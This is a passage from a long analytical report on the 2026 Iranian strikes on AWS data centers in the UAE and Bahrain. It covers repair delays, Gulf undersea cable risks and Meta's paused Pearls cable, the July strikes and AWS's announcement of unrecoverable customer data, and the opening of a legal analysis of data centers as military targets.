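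An Amazon spokesperson said the update concerned the problems that began in March, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. That is true of the UAE, but AWS later said the Bahrain region became unavailable only in April.

News outlets also counted the disrupted AWS services differently. Arab News gave 31 across both countries, while Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) gave 37 for the UAE alone. They may have looked at the page at different times. Tech Newsday wrote that full recovery could take nearly half a year, but AWS's notices don't include that estimate.

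### Why repairs take months

AWS had to repair the buildings, power and cooling, coordinate with the authorities and make sure its staff would be safe, as it said in its notices of 2 March. It has never published a schedule for this work or said which part takes longest, but most of it has to happen in order.

No one can enter a building hit by a drone until the authorities allow it, because it may contain unexploded munitions, loose concrete or live cables. Structural engineers then have to check the roof and floors. A full rack of servers can weigh a ton or more, which may be too much for a damaged floor even if people can walk on it safely.

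Power and cooling come next. High-voltage electricity from the grid passes through transformers, switchgear and batteries before it reaches a large data center's servers. Manufacturers build much of this equipment to order, and even before the war buyers could wait a year or more for a large transformer. AWS could borrow parts from other projects, but they would have to fit the building. Chillers and air-handling units pose a similar problem.

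Replacing servers is easier. Amazon buys them in bulk and could redirect some meant for other regions. Fourteen racks of EC2 servers, the number reported lost at one UAE site, would not by themselves take months to replace. But water and smoke can ruin many more, because soot and damp corrode circuit boards that still work on the day of the fire. New servers also arrive without customers' data. To recover it, engineers have to find the old disks, clean and test them, and work out which pieces of which files they hold.

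The war also made deliveries harder by disrupting supply routes, as Tech Newsday noted. Ships can reach Bahrain only through the Strait of Hormuz, next to Iran. The alternatives are air freight and the causeway from Saudi Arabia. The UAE, by contrast, has ports on the Gulf of Oman, outside the strait.

Amazon also had to decide whether to install new equipment in the same buildings while Iran could still attack them. It could start at once and risk losing the new transformers too, or wait and leave customers without a region. A new site would take even longer and be just as easy for Iran's drones to reach.

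### The ceasefire of 8 April

The ceasefire between the United States and Iran took effect on 8 April. It reduced the danger to repair crews, especially in the UAE, where Iranian attacks on non-military sites nearly stopped, but it did not shorten the wait for a transformer. The ceasefire had already lasted three weeks when AWS gave its estimate of several months, so the company evidently did not think the fighting was the only cause of delay.

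Customers saw no immediate improvement. On the day of the ceasefire, MongoDB repeated its warnings about both regions and switched from weekly to monthly updates.

Bahrain was also less safe than the UAE after the ceasefire. Iranian drones struck it again on 8 April, the day of the ceasefire. On 3 June, the UAE's foreign ministry condemned new drone and missile attacks on Bahrain in *UAE Strongly Condemns Terrorist Attacks by Iran on Bahrain*. Another drone attack followed early on 27 June, according to WAM's *Bahrain condemns Iranian drone attack on its territory* (2026). The United States and Iran had signed a memorandum ten days earlier. None of these reports mentions Amazon, but a company planning months of construction in Bahrain had to expect more attacks. Heavier fighting resumed in July.

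### What worked in June

By June, AWS had restored little in the UAE beyond what it had brought back in March. AWS had said on 30 April that customers could use the console and that some applications were running normally. But on 3 June MongoDB reported "significant impairments" and advised customers to move out rather than wait. AWS had not announced that either damaged zone was back in service.

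Traffic measurements are consistent with this. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many sites, found that traffic to the UAE region stayed low from April to June, and attributes this to the damage to the data centers. Some of the drop must also have come from customers who had followed AWS's advice to leave, and they would not necessarily come back once the equipment worked. Low traffic is therefore a poor measure of how much AWS had repaired.

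No services had returned in Bahrain. Elastic posted updates on 1, 15 and 29 June, each with the same advice to "assume the region is unavailable for the foreseeable future".

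## Undersea cables in the Gulf and Meta's paused project

Customers that AWS told to leave the Gulf had to move their data over the fiber-optic cables that connect the region to the rest of the world. As far as is publicly known, the war had not damaged any of these cables by early November 2026. But it stopped companies from laying new ones, including the Gulf section of 2Africa, a cable system led by Meta, and left very few ships able to repair a break.

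### Cables through Hormuz and the Red Sea

*The Hormuz digital chokepoint*, a late April Reuters article carried by the Oman Observer, names three of the main cable systems in the Strait of Hormuz. AAE-1 connects Southeast Asia to Europe through Egypt, with landing points in the UAE, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. FALCON connects the Gulf to India, Sri Lanka, Sudan and Egypt, and Gulf Bridge links all the Gulf countries, including Iran.

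Sources disagree on how many cables run through the strait. The industry's International Cable Protection Committee counted five active cable segments in *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The telecom research firm TeleGeography counted six, according to Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026). An IRGC general has spoken of seven.

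Most of these cables lie close together on the Omani side, so one attack or one dragging anchor could break several of them. In March, Mauldin (2026) wrote in *Navigating Hostile Waters* that operators had laid all of them in Omani waters because of their long-standing difficulties with Iran. Mauldin, TeleGeography's research director, later told CNN that FALCON and Gulf Bridge run through Iranian waters (Salem and Tamimi, 2026, *Iran eyes a new source of power deep beneath the Strait of Hormuz*).

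The UAE is less exposed than its neighbors because most of its cables land at Fujairah, on the Gulf of Oman, outside the strait. Most of Saudi Arabia's international capacity arrives on its Red Sea coast. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar have only Gulf coasts, but Mauldin notes that all three have land connections to Saudi Arabia, and Kuwait has one to Iraq. Ynet's statement that they depend entirely on the strait is therefore wrong. Still, AWS's Bahrain region has more vulnerable connections than its UAE region.

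Less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth passes through Hormuz. Much larger figures usually refer to the Red Sea. In *Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet*, Cochrane (2026) estimates that about 30% of global traffic passes through Egypt and the Red Sea, but the article's introduction attributes a third of the world's traffic to cables in the Persian Gulf. The International Cable Protection Committee has warned about confusing the two regions.

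Most data traffic between Europe and Asia goes through the Red Sea, which is about 900 miles from Hormuz at its closest. The main cables on that route include AAE-1, SEA-ME-WE 5 and Europe India Gateway, according to FastNetMon's *The Strait of Hormuz & Beyond* (2026). AAE-1 also runs through Hormuz to reach Qatar. Many Gulf cables are branches of larger systems like these, so a break in the strait could cut off Gulf customers while traffic between Europe and Asia kept flowing. Data sent from Bahrain to Europe by undersea cable has to pass Hormuz, Yemen and Egypt, and a break at any of these points can stop it.

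### How an intact data center can be cut off

Even with power, cooling and working servers, a data center is useless to people whose requests cannot reach it. If the international cables fail, users abroad lose the service, while users in the data center's country may notice little because domestic fiber carries their traffic. Local users can also lose the service if it relies on something in another country, such as a payment network or a system that checks passwords.

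Damage to undersea cables is more likely to cause congestion in the Gulf than to isolate it completely. Mauldin warned that the region's land networks may not have enough capacity for all the traffic from damaged cables. Slower transfers would especially hurt a company trying to rescue its data. Copying a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) takes about nine days at 10 gigabits per second, or about three months if congestion cuts the speed to 1 gigabit per second. UAE customers had only about sixteen hours before the second zone failed.

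Moving abroad also makes a company more dependent on cables. When a bank's app runs in the UAE, a customer in Dubai can check a balance without the request leaving the country. If the bank moves the app to Frankfurt, every such request and its reply must cross the region's borders. Customers who followed AWS's advice to leave therefore reduced their risk from drones but increased their risk from a cable break. This made sense in March, when drones had hit data centers and the cables were intact.

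Satellites can't replace the cables. They carry far less data at a higher price, and Mauldin told Reuters that they also depend on networks on land.

### Meta's pause in March 2026

Meta and its partners designed 2Africa to circle Africa. According to the consortium's announcement in MyJoyOnline, they later added a branch called Pearls, which lands in Oman (Barka), the UAE (Abu Dhabi and Kalba), Qatar (Doha), Bahrain (Manama), Kuwait, Iraq (Al-Faw), Saudi Arabia (Al Khobar), Pakistan (Karachi) and India (Mumbai). Pearls brings the system's planned length to 45,000 km. Capacity Media's *Bharti Airtel lands 2Africa Pearls cable in India with Meta and center3* gives its capacity as more than 100 terabits per second.

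The project was behind schedule before the war. In November 2025, Meta announced that the core system was complete and that Pearls would start operating in 2026, as TechCentral reported. But Bloomberg's *Google, Meta Delay Red Sea Cables as Security Risks Rattle Plans* (2025) found that the southern Red Sea section was still unfinished. Meta had stopped work there after Houthi attacks and trouble getting permits.

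Bloomberg reported the Gulf pause on 12 March 2026, according to TeleGeography's list of press coverage. Alcatel Submarine Networks (ASN), the French state-owned company laying Pearls, could no longer work safely, according to people familiar with the matter. It had sent customers force majeure notices, which claim release from a contract because of events beyond a company's control. Its ship, the *Ile de Batz*, had been working in the Gulf for several months and was stuck near Dammam, Saudi Arabia. ASN had laid much of the cable but had not yet connected it to all the landing stations.

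Neither company publicly said when work stopped, but it was most likely between the outbreak of war on 28 February and Bloomberg's report. ASN referred questions to Meta, which declined to comment, so the first account relied on unnamed sources. Ryan Sher, chief operating officer of the West Indian Ocean Cable Company, a partner in the project, confirmed the pause in June. He told the Financial Times that laying would remain "on pause" until there were firm security guarantees, according to Startmag's *The submarine cable blockade threatens the Gulf's tech ambitions. FT report*.

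Iran International's *Alcatel pauses subsea cable repairs in Persian Gulf as Iran plans fees* (2026) gives another reason for ASN's decision. It cites Windward, a maritime intelligence company, which said on 18 May that ASN had paused repairs after Iran demanded permits and "protection fees". ASN had issued its force majeure notices two months earlier, so these demands do not explain the original pause, though they may have added to the difficulty.

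Pearls was still unfinished in the autumn. On 6 November, Ynet, citing TeleGeography, listed three cables under construction in the strait: 2Africa, Sea-Me-We 6 and Fibre in Gulf. As of early December 2026, there is no known announcement that ASN had resumed work in the Gulf. Even when Pearls is finished, its traffic to Europe will presumably have to go around Africa or over land until the Red Sea section is complete.

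### What stops cable work in wartime

A cable ship is an easy target during a repair because it has to stay almost still while its crew finds the damaged section, lifts the ends from the seabed and joins them to new cable. Repairs can go ahead only if shipowners and their insurers accept the danger to the vessel and crew, and they may refuse because of mines even when nobody is shooting.

The ship also needs permission to enter the country's waters. Mauldin told Reuters that permits are often one of the biggest problems in repair work, even in peacetime. In May, IRGC-linked media described a plan to charge cable companies for licenses and give Iranian firms exclusive repair rights. American sanctions bar the large technology companies from paying Iran. Salem and Tamimi quote Irini Papanicolopulu, a professor of international law at SOAS in London, who said Iran must honor the contracts for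 existing cables but may set conditions for new ones in its territorial sea. That right would not extend to cables on the Omani side.

Repair ships were also scarce. The Emirati company e-Marine handles repairs in the Gulf and had five vessels, but Mauldin found that only one was inside the Gulf in mid-March. If several cables had broken while the strait was closed, that ship would have had to repair them one at a time.

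Cable repairs elsewhere have taken much longer where access was difficult. In November 2024, crews fixed two damaged Baltic cables within two weeks, according to the International Cable Protection Committee. In the Red Sea, a ship damaged by the Houthis dragged its anchor for two weeks in 2024 and broke three cables, which took six months to repair. Four more cables failed there in September 2025. Three were working again after five months, and the fourth was still out of service in March 2026.

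The April ceasefire did not remove these obstacles. EnterpriseAM reported that intercepted Iranian missiles had left unexploded munitions in the Gulf, so companies would have to survey the seabed for these, as well as for mines and recently sunken ships, before laying cable again. Startmag reported that cable ships had moved to projects elsewhere and might take months to return. In August, Aziz Aluthman Fakhroo, the head of the Qatari telecom company Ooredoo, said his company still could not get cable-laying ships through Hormuz.

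### Cable damage and threats during the war

Reuters reported in late April that the war had so far spared the undersea cables, and Cochrane wrote on 26 May that none in the strait had been damaged. Iran threatened the cables again in October, but EconoTimes' *Hormuz Cable Warning Puts Satellite Backup in Focus* (2026) notes that the Iranian report of the threat mentioned no cuts. ASN's pause affected repair work in general, but no specific Gulf repair is known to have been delayed.

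This does not prove that every cable remained intact. The International Cable Protection Committee says fault data is confidential to each cable's owner, and many faults never become public because operators immediately reroute traffic. Fishing and anchors cause most of the 150 to 200 faults that occur worldwide each year. A minor fault in the Gulf could have gone unannounced, but a break in several cables at once would have been hard to hide.

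Iran's threats became more specific over the year. After the proposal for fees in May, the Wall Street Journal reported in mid-August that the IRGC had plans to sabotage cables, according to The Jerusalem Post. In October, IRGC general Yadollah Javani threatened the cables beneath Hormuz if anyone attacked Iran's infrastructure. Two senior Iranian security officials then told Reuters that Iran also planned to prevent repairs, according to Ynet's *Iran plans to cut Gulf internet cables and block repairs* (2026). Blocking repairs could matter more than the cuts themselves, because it could extend an outage from weeks to months.

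Ships linked to Iran also behaved suspiciously near cables in October. Windward told the Financial Times that three oil tankers under American sanctions had slowed or circled over cable routes in the Gulf of Oman. One of them, the *Celestial Sea*, circled above 2Africa for about four hours on 14 October and switched off its tracking system the next day. An Iranian fishing boat stayed over two other cables from 21 to 26 October.

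Windward thought the ships might have been mapping the routes or placing explosives. It had no direct evidence of either, and sanctioned tankers often turn off their tracking systems to hide their oil trade. But the ships were in the Gulf of Oman, where the UAE's main cables come ashore, so landing cables outside the strait does not put them beyond Iran's reach.

### Land routes and other alternatives

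Before the war, cable companies saw the Gulf as a way around the Red Sea. Sea-Me-We 6, for example, was to run to Bahrain and continue over land through Saudi Arabia. With both sea routes in danger, governments and telecom companies have put more effort into land routes. Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf's AI boom is driving the race to control the data highways*, describes four projects:

| Project | Route | Size and cost | Timing |
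|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre in Gulf | Oman to Iraq by sea, then through Turkey to Europe | Almost 2,000 km of undersea cable; up to 720 terabits per second; over $500 million | Undersea system due in late 2027 |
| SONIC | Jeddah through Riyadh to Muscat | 1,931 km | Due within 24 months of February 2025 |
| SilkLink | Through Syria to the Mediterranean port of Tartus, with links to Jordan, Lebanon and Turkey | 4,500 km; $800 million | First phase to start 18 to 24 months after February 2026 |
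| WorldLink | UAE to Iraq by sea, then through Turkey | $700 million | In phases over five years |

Ooredoo's Fibre in Gulf avoids the Red Sea but passes through the Strait of Hormuz, which is also dangerous. Ooredoo was building the land sections and surveying the seabed elsewhere while it waited for access. Startmag lists WorldLink, which also needs a cable through Gulf waters, among the stalled projects.

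SONIC, a joint project of Ooredoo and the Saudi telecom company STC, is the only one of the four that would connect Oman's coast outside Hormuz directly to the Red Sea. From Jeddah, traffic could go north to Egypt without passing Yemen. But it would then cross Egypt, where many other cables also run, so a failure there could still cut the route to Europe. SilkLink would avoid Egypt but depends on stability in Syria, which has only recently emerged from a long civil war.

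A route through Iraq could also be faster. The Iraqi telecom company iQ Networks estimates that data could get from the Gulf to Europe in about 70 milliseconds, compared with 150 on some undersea routes, according to Noon Post. The company already runs a network across Iraq, partly along protected land near oil facilities. But a major international route would need reliable electricity and security along its whole length, according to the same article. Militias backed by Iran also have influence in Iraq's telecom industry, so a land cable through Iraq could avoid Hormuz and still be within reach of Iran's allies. *Rise of the E-Militias*, a study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, examines that influence in detail.

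Large cloud companies want several of these routes. In other major markets they typically use four or five physically separate paths, according to a WIRED article copied in Askhoma's *The Gulf's AI Boom Has an Undersea Cable Problem*. Delays make this harder because demand keeps rising. Fakhroo estimated that traffic between Europe and Asia grows by about 30% a year, which would double it in a little over two and a half years.

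Meta is also planning Project Waterworth, a cable connecting the United States, India, South Africa and Brazil without entering the Middle East. It is years from completion and would do little for data centers in the Gulf, which would need other cables to reach it.

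## The July missile strikes on Bahrain and the permanent loss of customer data

Between 18 and 24 July, Iran attacked two data-center sites in Bahrain twice each. The AWS region there had been offline since April, so the attacks did not interrupt any working service for customers. On 15 September, AWS told customers that it could not restore data they had stored only in Bahrain, or only in mec1-az2 in the UAE. It did not say how much of the Bahrain data was lost in July.

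### How the ceasefire collapsed

The memorandum of 17 June gave the United States and Iran 60 days to negotiate a full agreement and put off the hardest subjects, including Iran's nuclear program and American sanctions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the two governments disagreed about what it meant. American officials expected ships to use the Strait of Hormuz without charge, as they had before the war, but Iran insisted that the memorandum gave it substantial authority over the strait. According to a Council on Foreign Relations timeline, Iran's foreign ministry had already said that it could charge for services there, although President Trump had promised that passage would be "permanently toll-free".

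The two sides clashed over the strait for several days in late June, and the ceasefire ended on 8 July. Fortune (2026) traces the escalation to Iranian fire on ships trying to pass through the strait. The United States then bombed Iran's coast and infrastructure for nearly two weeks. Bahrain and Kuwait also attacked Iran in early July, according to ACLED, and both host important American bases. Those attacks and the bases help explain why Iran attacked non-military sites in both countries that month.

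### The IRGC's claim of 21 July

On 21 July, the IRGC said it had fired several cruise missiles at Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain and destroyed it. It called the attack retaliation for an American strike on Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant under construction in southwestern Iran. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) adds that the IRGC claimed attacks on American radars and air defenses in two other parts of Bahrain, Muharraq and Riffa.

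The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain* dates the claim to Monday, 20 July, a day earlier than most accounts. The newspaper published the article on Tuesday morning, so the IRGC may have announced the strike overnight. The article also quotes the IRGC as saying it wanted to clear the region of radars and air defenses before larger attacks. That aim hardly applies to a data center, for which Darkhovin is the more relevant explanation.

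Nobody confirmed the claim at the time. Bahrain said it had intercepted Iranian attacks but did not say what Iran had aimed at or damaged, and Amazon did not comment. AWS's dashboard listed the Bahrain region as unavailable, but it had done so since 30 April, so the listing was not evidence for the claim.

The IRGC's wording is poor evidence of how bad the damage was. In July it said it had "attacked and destroyed" the center's main infrastructure, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). It had used the same words about Amazon's Bahrain data center on 2 April. Three days after the July claim, it announced that it had destroyed "the remnants". Some of these statements may refer to different buildings, but the IRGC seems to announce destruction whenever it believes it has hit something.

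### Four strikes on two sites

METIS, an online database of security incidents, has an entry for each of the four attacks. On 18 July, according to *UAV event in Bahrain on Sat 18th July 2026* (2026), Iranian projectiles hit a data center at Askar and the electrical substation that supplies it. The building belongs to Batelco, which hosts servers that AWS uses. *Missile event in Bahrain on Tue 21st July 2026* reports that cruise missiles hit the same building and substation again. The IRGC announced this attack as a strike on Amazon.

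Iran then attacked a site at Zallaq that Amazon itself owns. *UAV event in Bahrain on Wed 22nd July 2026* cites only the IRGC's claim as evidence that the first attack there caused damage. *UAV event in Bahrain on Fri 24th July 2026* reports that satellite imagery confirmed a hit in the second attack.

| Date | Site | Weapon | IRGC's description | Evidence of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Batelco, Askar | Unknown | An "enemy information data center" | METIS records a direct hit; satellite images show damage at the site |
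| 21 July | Batelco, Askar | Cruise missiles | Amazon's data infrastructure, destroyed | METIS records a direct hit; satellite images show damage at the site |
| 22 July | Amazon, Zallaq | Drone | The data center's core infrastructure, hit | IRGC's claim only |
| 24 July | Amazon, Zallaq | Unknown | "The remnants" of the data center, destroyed | Satellite images confirm a hit |

METIS classes the attacks of 18 and 24 July as drone strikes because that is its default when the weapon is unknown. Cruise missiles are therefore recorded for only one of the four attacks.

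The IRGC's claim of 21 July was partly right. Its missiles apparently hit a data center with a connection to AWS, but the building was Batelco's, and the IRGC had described it three days earlier without mentioning Amazon. Zallaq was only part of Amazon's operation in Bahrain, although METIS gives it the code for the whole region, me-south-1. One site can't contain all of a region's zones. AWS has not said which zone was at Zallaq, or whether any part of a zone was at Askar.

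News reports, including *卫星图像显示亚马逊巴林数据中心遭伊朗导弹重创* (2026) by the Chinese financial news site 中财网, attribute the dates of all four attacks to ACLED. ACLED's own report of 4 August does not mention Askar or Zallaq. It counts seven attacks on non-military sites in Bahrain between 18 June and the end of July but does not list them. The METIS entries match the dates attributed to ACLED but do not identify their sources, and METIS warns that it cannot verify what its sources say. METIS may be using ACLED's data, in which case its entries do not independently confirm the dates.

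ACLED's totals make the attacks plausible. It recorded 15 attacks since February on Bahraini commercial sites outside energy and transport, a category that includes data centers, and eight on energy sites, although its report describes energy as the main target in Bahrain. Air defenses stopped only 11 of the 34 attacks on non-military sites there. ACLED also mentions reports that American forces, short of interceptors, let through some projectiles that did not threaten them. Bahrain's statement that it intercepted attacks on 21 July therefore does not rule out a hit at Askar.

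### What the satellite images show

The best independent evidence is a Bloomberg investigation from late July. Tasnim had published detailed satellite images of heavy damage at Zallaq and Askar. Bloomberg compared them with images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. The Sentinel-2 images also showed damage at both sites, and 中财网 reports that it was in the same places as in Tasnim's.

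Sentinel-2 images are free to download, but each pixel covers a square ten meters across, so a server hall 100 meters long and 50 meters wide fills about 50 pixels. Analysts compare images from before and after an attack. A burned or collapsed roof is easy to see because it changes the color of several neighboring pixels, but a hole two meters wide changes only a small part of one pixel and may not show. Even SynMax's sharper images from March could have missed a hole that small.

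The satellites also pass over only every few days. A picture from late July can show that Zallaq was damaged after the previous clear image, but it may not distinguish the 22 July attack from the 24 July one, and it does not show which weapon was used. At the request of the United States, the European Union had also begun to delay some images of shipping routes near Hormuz by 24 hours. That delay matters for tracking ships but does not hinder a search for a burned roof.

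Antipov (2026), in *Облачные провайдеры стали военной целью*, a Russian article on the satellite images, also notes that they cannot establish the condition of the servers, cooling, power supply or internal networks. Visible damage to the building can overstate or understate the damage inside. A missile may wreck an office wing and leave every disk intact, or make a small hole and start a fire that ruins a whole hall with smoke and firefighting water. In the UAE in March, AWS's losses came partly from firefighting and power cuts, which satellite images would not have shown.

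Tasnim's images are sharper than the European ones, but they come from a party to the war, which had a reason to choose or alter them. Iran could not alter the European images, and they show damage in the same places, so Iran is unlikely to have invented it. They do not confirm the finer details in Tasnim's images. Together, the two sets are good evidence that Iran hit both sites, but they do not show that it destroyed them, and Antipov found no independent confirmation that it did.

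### The announcement of 15 September

On 15 September, AWS posted its first dashboard updates on the two regions in four and a half months. In the UAE, it had decided "after a thorough assessment" that it could not restore access to resources and data "hosted exclusively" in mec1-az2, the zone that had the fire on 1 March. AWS was still working on the region's other two zones and on what it called regional resources, according to the copy of the notice in StatusGator's *Amazon Web Services Region Availability*.

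The update on Bahrain listed no such exceptions. AWS could not restore anything that existed only in that region. It said the damage affected several zones and exceeded what its regional and multi-zone services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

The word "exclusively" matters because AWS customers often have more copies of their data than they realize. Suppose a company in the UAE ran its accounts on one server in mec1-az2 and took a snapshot of the disk every night. The disk is lost, but the latest snapshot may still be recoverable because AWS keeps snapshots in S3, which spans the whole region. A company that did the same in Bahrain lost both the disk and the snapshots.

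| Where the only copy was | What AWS said in September |
|---|---|
| A disk in mec1-az2 | Cannot restore it |
| A disk in mec1-az1 or mec1-az3 | Still working on recovery |
| S3 files, snapshots and other regional data in the UAE | Still working on recovery |
| Anything in the Bahrain region | Cannot restore it |

Customers in Bahrain could therefore lose everything even if they had spread their systems over all three zones and made regular backups inside the region.

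AWS wrote that most customers had already resumed work in other regions by restoring backups, copying data while they could still reach it, or finding other ways to cope with data they could not reach (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). AWS did not say how many customers lost data, or how much. Many customers could still have been unable to resume work, and some that did resume may not have recovered their old records.

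The company also did not explain why it could not recover the data. "Unable to restore access" could mean that fire and water destroyed the disks, or that many disks survived but too few to rebuild the files S3 had spread across zones. Customers lose their data either way, but the difference matters for understanding how drone and missile strikes affect stored data.

### Whether the March drones caused the Bahrain loss

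Most coverage of the announcement attributed the loss to the drone strikes of early March. *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026) and *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) both did so without mentioning the July strikes. This explanation fits mec1-az2, which has no known later strike, but not Bahrain, where the March strike disabled only one zone and the other two kept the region running for three weeks. Markovic's account is better because it includes the failure of a second zone in April, but it also omits the July strikes.

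It is unclear whether the damage in March and April destroyed all the data or whether some of it survived until July. On 30 April, AWS described the Bahrain region as unavailable but expected normal operations to return in several months. In July, missiles and drones hit one of Amazon's own sites and a building that housed equipment for AWS. By September, AWS had given up on recovering the data.

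AWS had also expected its UAE region to recover in several months, and it also gave up on mec1-az2 there, although ACLED recorded no attack on a non-military site in the UAE in July. The forecast for Bahrain could likewise have worsened because engineers finally inspected the equipment and found it beyond repair.

But the two losses differ in extent. In the UAE, drones disabled two zones in March, and AWS wrote off only one of them. In Bahrain, it wrote off everything, including disks in the third zone, which is not known to have been damaged in the spring. The July strikes are an obvious possible cause of the greater loss in Bahrain. The strike of 1 April is another, since customers lost the use of the whole region that day or the next. AWS may also have concluded that its staff could not safely recover disks in a country that Iran was still attacking.

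The spring attacks had cut customers off from their data. The July strikes probably caused the permanent loss of at least some of it, but only AWS can confirm this, by publishing when each zone's disks became unrecoverable. AWS has not publicly discussed the July strikes.

### Why mec1-az1 was still affected

In early March, AWS wrote that mec1-az1, the only UAE zone that no drone had hit, "continues to operate normally". According to the notice copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, some services there had problems only because they depended on the other two zones. In September, AWS listed mec1-az1 among the "other affected" zones whose resources it was trying to recover.

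AWS has not explained the change, but it did not happen suddenly in September. The 30 April notice had already described damage to the UAE region as a whole, without identifying any zone as healthy, and w.media was still quoting that notice in July.

A likely explanation is that the building is intact but the systems around it are not. Grafana, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, described one such problem on 27 May in *Complete outage in prod-me-central-1* (2026). Websites use certificates to prove their identity to visitors, and the certificates for Grafana's UAE service were about to expire. Grafana had uploaded new ones to AWS, but AWS's systems could not copy them to every load balancer, the equipment that distributes incoming requests among servers. Visitors would therefore soon see security warnings.

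A server in an undamaged building can become unusable in this way. It keeps running for weeks, but its owner can't renew certificates, replace failed disks or restart it elsewhere, so each small fault becomes permanent. By September, six months of such faults could well have made a working zone count as "affected". Grafana did not say which zones it used, so its case shows how this can happen but doesn't prove that it happened in mec1-az1.

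A later strike could also have damaged mec1-az1 or its power supply, since Iran attacked many other non-military sites in the UAE before the April ceasefire. However, no source reports such a strike, and AWS did announce the hits on the other two zones. In September, AWS wrote of recovering resources "hosted in" mec1-az1, which could mean repairing equipment there or only making it reachable again.

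### The war and the two regions in December 2026

The last known strike on Zallaq was on 24 July, after which Iran and the United States stopped bombing each other for a few days. Mediators from Qatar and Pakistan tried to revive the interim deal, but by late August the United States had left the talks and turned to economic pressure, according to CP24 (2026). On 1 September, the Gulf Daily News (2026) ran a headline saying that Bahrain had condemned the "latest attacks by Tehran".

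The war continued in early December, less intensely than in March. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described talks as stalled, with both sides still exchanging strikes. The United States was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran said it controlled the Strait of Hormuz and had attacked ships there. On 4 December, the US military said it had destroyed another Iranian sea drone that was laying mines in the strait (Pavithran, Menon and colleagues, *US destroys another Iranian sea drone in Hormuz, CENTCOM says*, 2026).

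Neither side seemed close to a settlement. Trump said on 1 December, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer". According to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), Iranian officials replied that they had "clear, specific" plans to break the blockade, and that if Iran could not export oil, nobody in the region would. Gulf states were still under attack. A late November headline in CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Iran was accused of a deadly drone attack in Kuwait.

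No later AWS statement on either region is publicly known, so the position of 15 September is the latest available:

| | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Heavily impaired; AWS working on two of the three zones | None |
| Data | Anything held only in mec1-az2 lost; other recovery work continues | Anything held only in the region lost |
| Rebuilding | AWS is replacing damaged infrastructure; no completion date | No published plan |
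| Next update | "In the coming months" | Early 2027 |

AWS promised customers in Bahrain its long-term support, but it doesn't say it will rebuild there in the statement Markovic quotes. It has committed more firmly to the UAE, where it says it is already replacing equipment. The UAE is also a safer place to do so, since ACLED expected Bahrain to remain one of Iran's main targets if fighting flared up. The UAE was considering underground data centers, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

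Amazon can probably afford to rebuild in Bahrain. It planned to spend $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, and AWS took in $42.2 billion in revenue in the second quarter, as Haranas notes. But computing capacity was scarce worldwide. Amazon can't earn money elsewhere from servers it sends to Bahrain, and another missile strike could destroy them.

Outside observers may not learn of a recovery quickly. MongoDB marked its notice on the two regions "resolved" on 3 September, but explained in the same entry that the problem was ongoing and that it only wanted to tidy its status page.

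On 31 August, AWS said its first Saudi region was still on track to open in December, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). There was no confirmation by early December that it had opened. Former Bahrain customers could use the Saudi region to run their services closer to home again, but they would have to bring their own copies of their data.

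## Whether a commercial data center is a lawful military target

Iran presented the AWS data centers as part of its enemies' war effort. Under the law of armed conflict, a data center that serves banks and delivery apps is a civilian object, which nobody may attack. It becomes a military objective only if it contributes to military action and damaging it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. No public evidence shows that the AWS sites in the Gulf met this test. Most lawyers who assessed the strikes in 2026 either thought them unlawful or said too little was known to decide. Separate rules govern whether Iran could use force in the UAE and Bahrain at all.

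### The rules and the states they bind

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 52 divides all objects into military objectives and civilian objects. An attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object is helping the enemy's military action must presume that it is not. The article's examples of such objects are places of worship, houses and schools, but the words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive.

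Two other rules protect civilians even when the target is a military objective. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage are "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians. They must also call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian, and warn civilians in advance where circumstances allow.

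A warning does not make a civilian building a lawful target. On 31 March, the IRGC told employees of eighteen companies to leave their workplaces. This may have reduced the danger to them, but it did not show that the offices were military objectives.

The Dutch Treaty Database lists the UAE as a party to the Protocol, and Bahrain is also a party. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, so the treaty itself did not bind Iran. This makes little difference because the Protocol's targeting rules are also customary law, which binds every state, as Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain in the main legal study of the strikes, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (Just Security, March 2026). The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual uses the same definition of a military objective. Under the manual, commanders are to presume that an object is protected unless the available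 information indicates otherwise.

Although the UAE and Bahrain had not joined the offensive against Iran, Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that Iran's bombardment itself started an armed conflict with both countries, so these rules applied to the AWS strikes.

### The two-part test of a military objective

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

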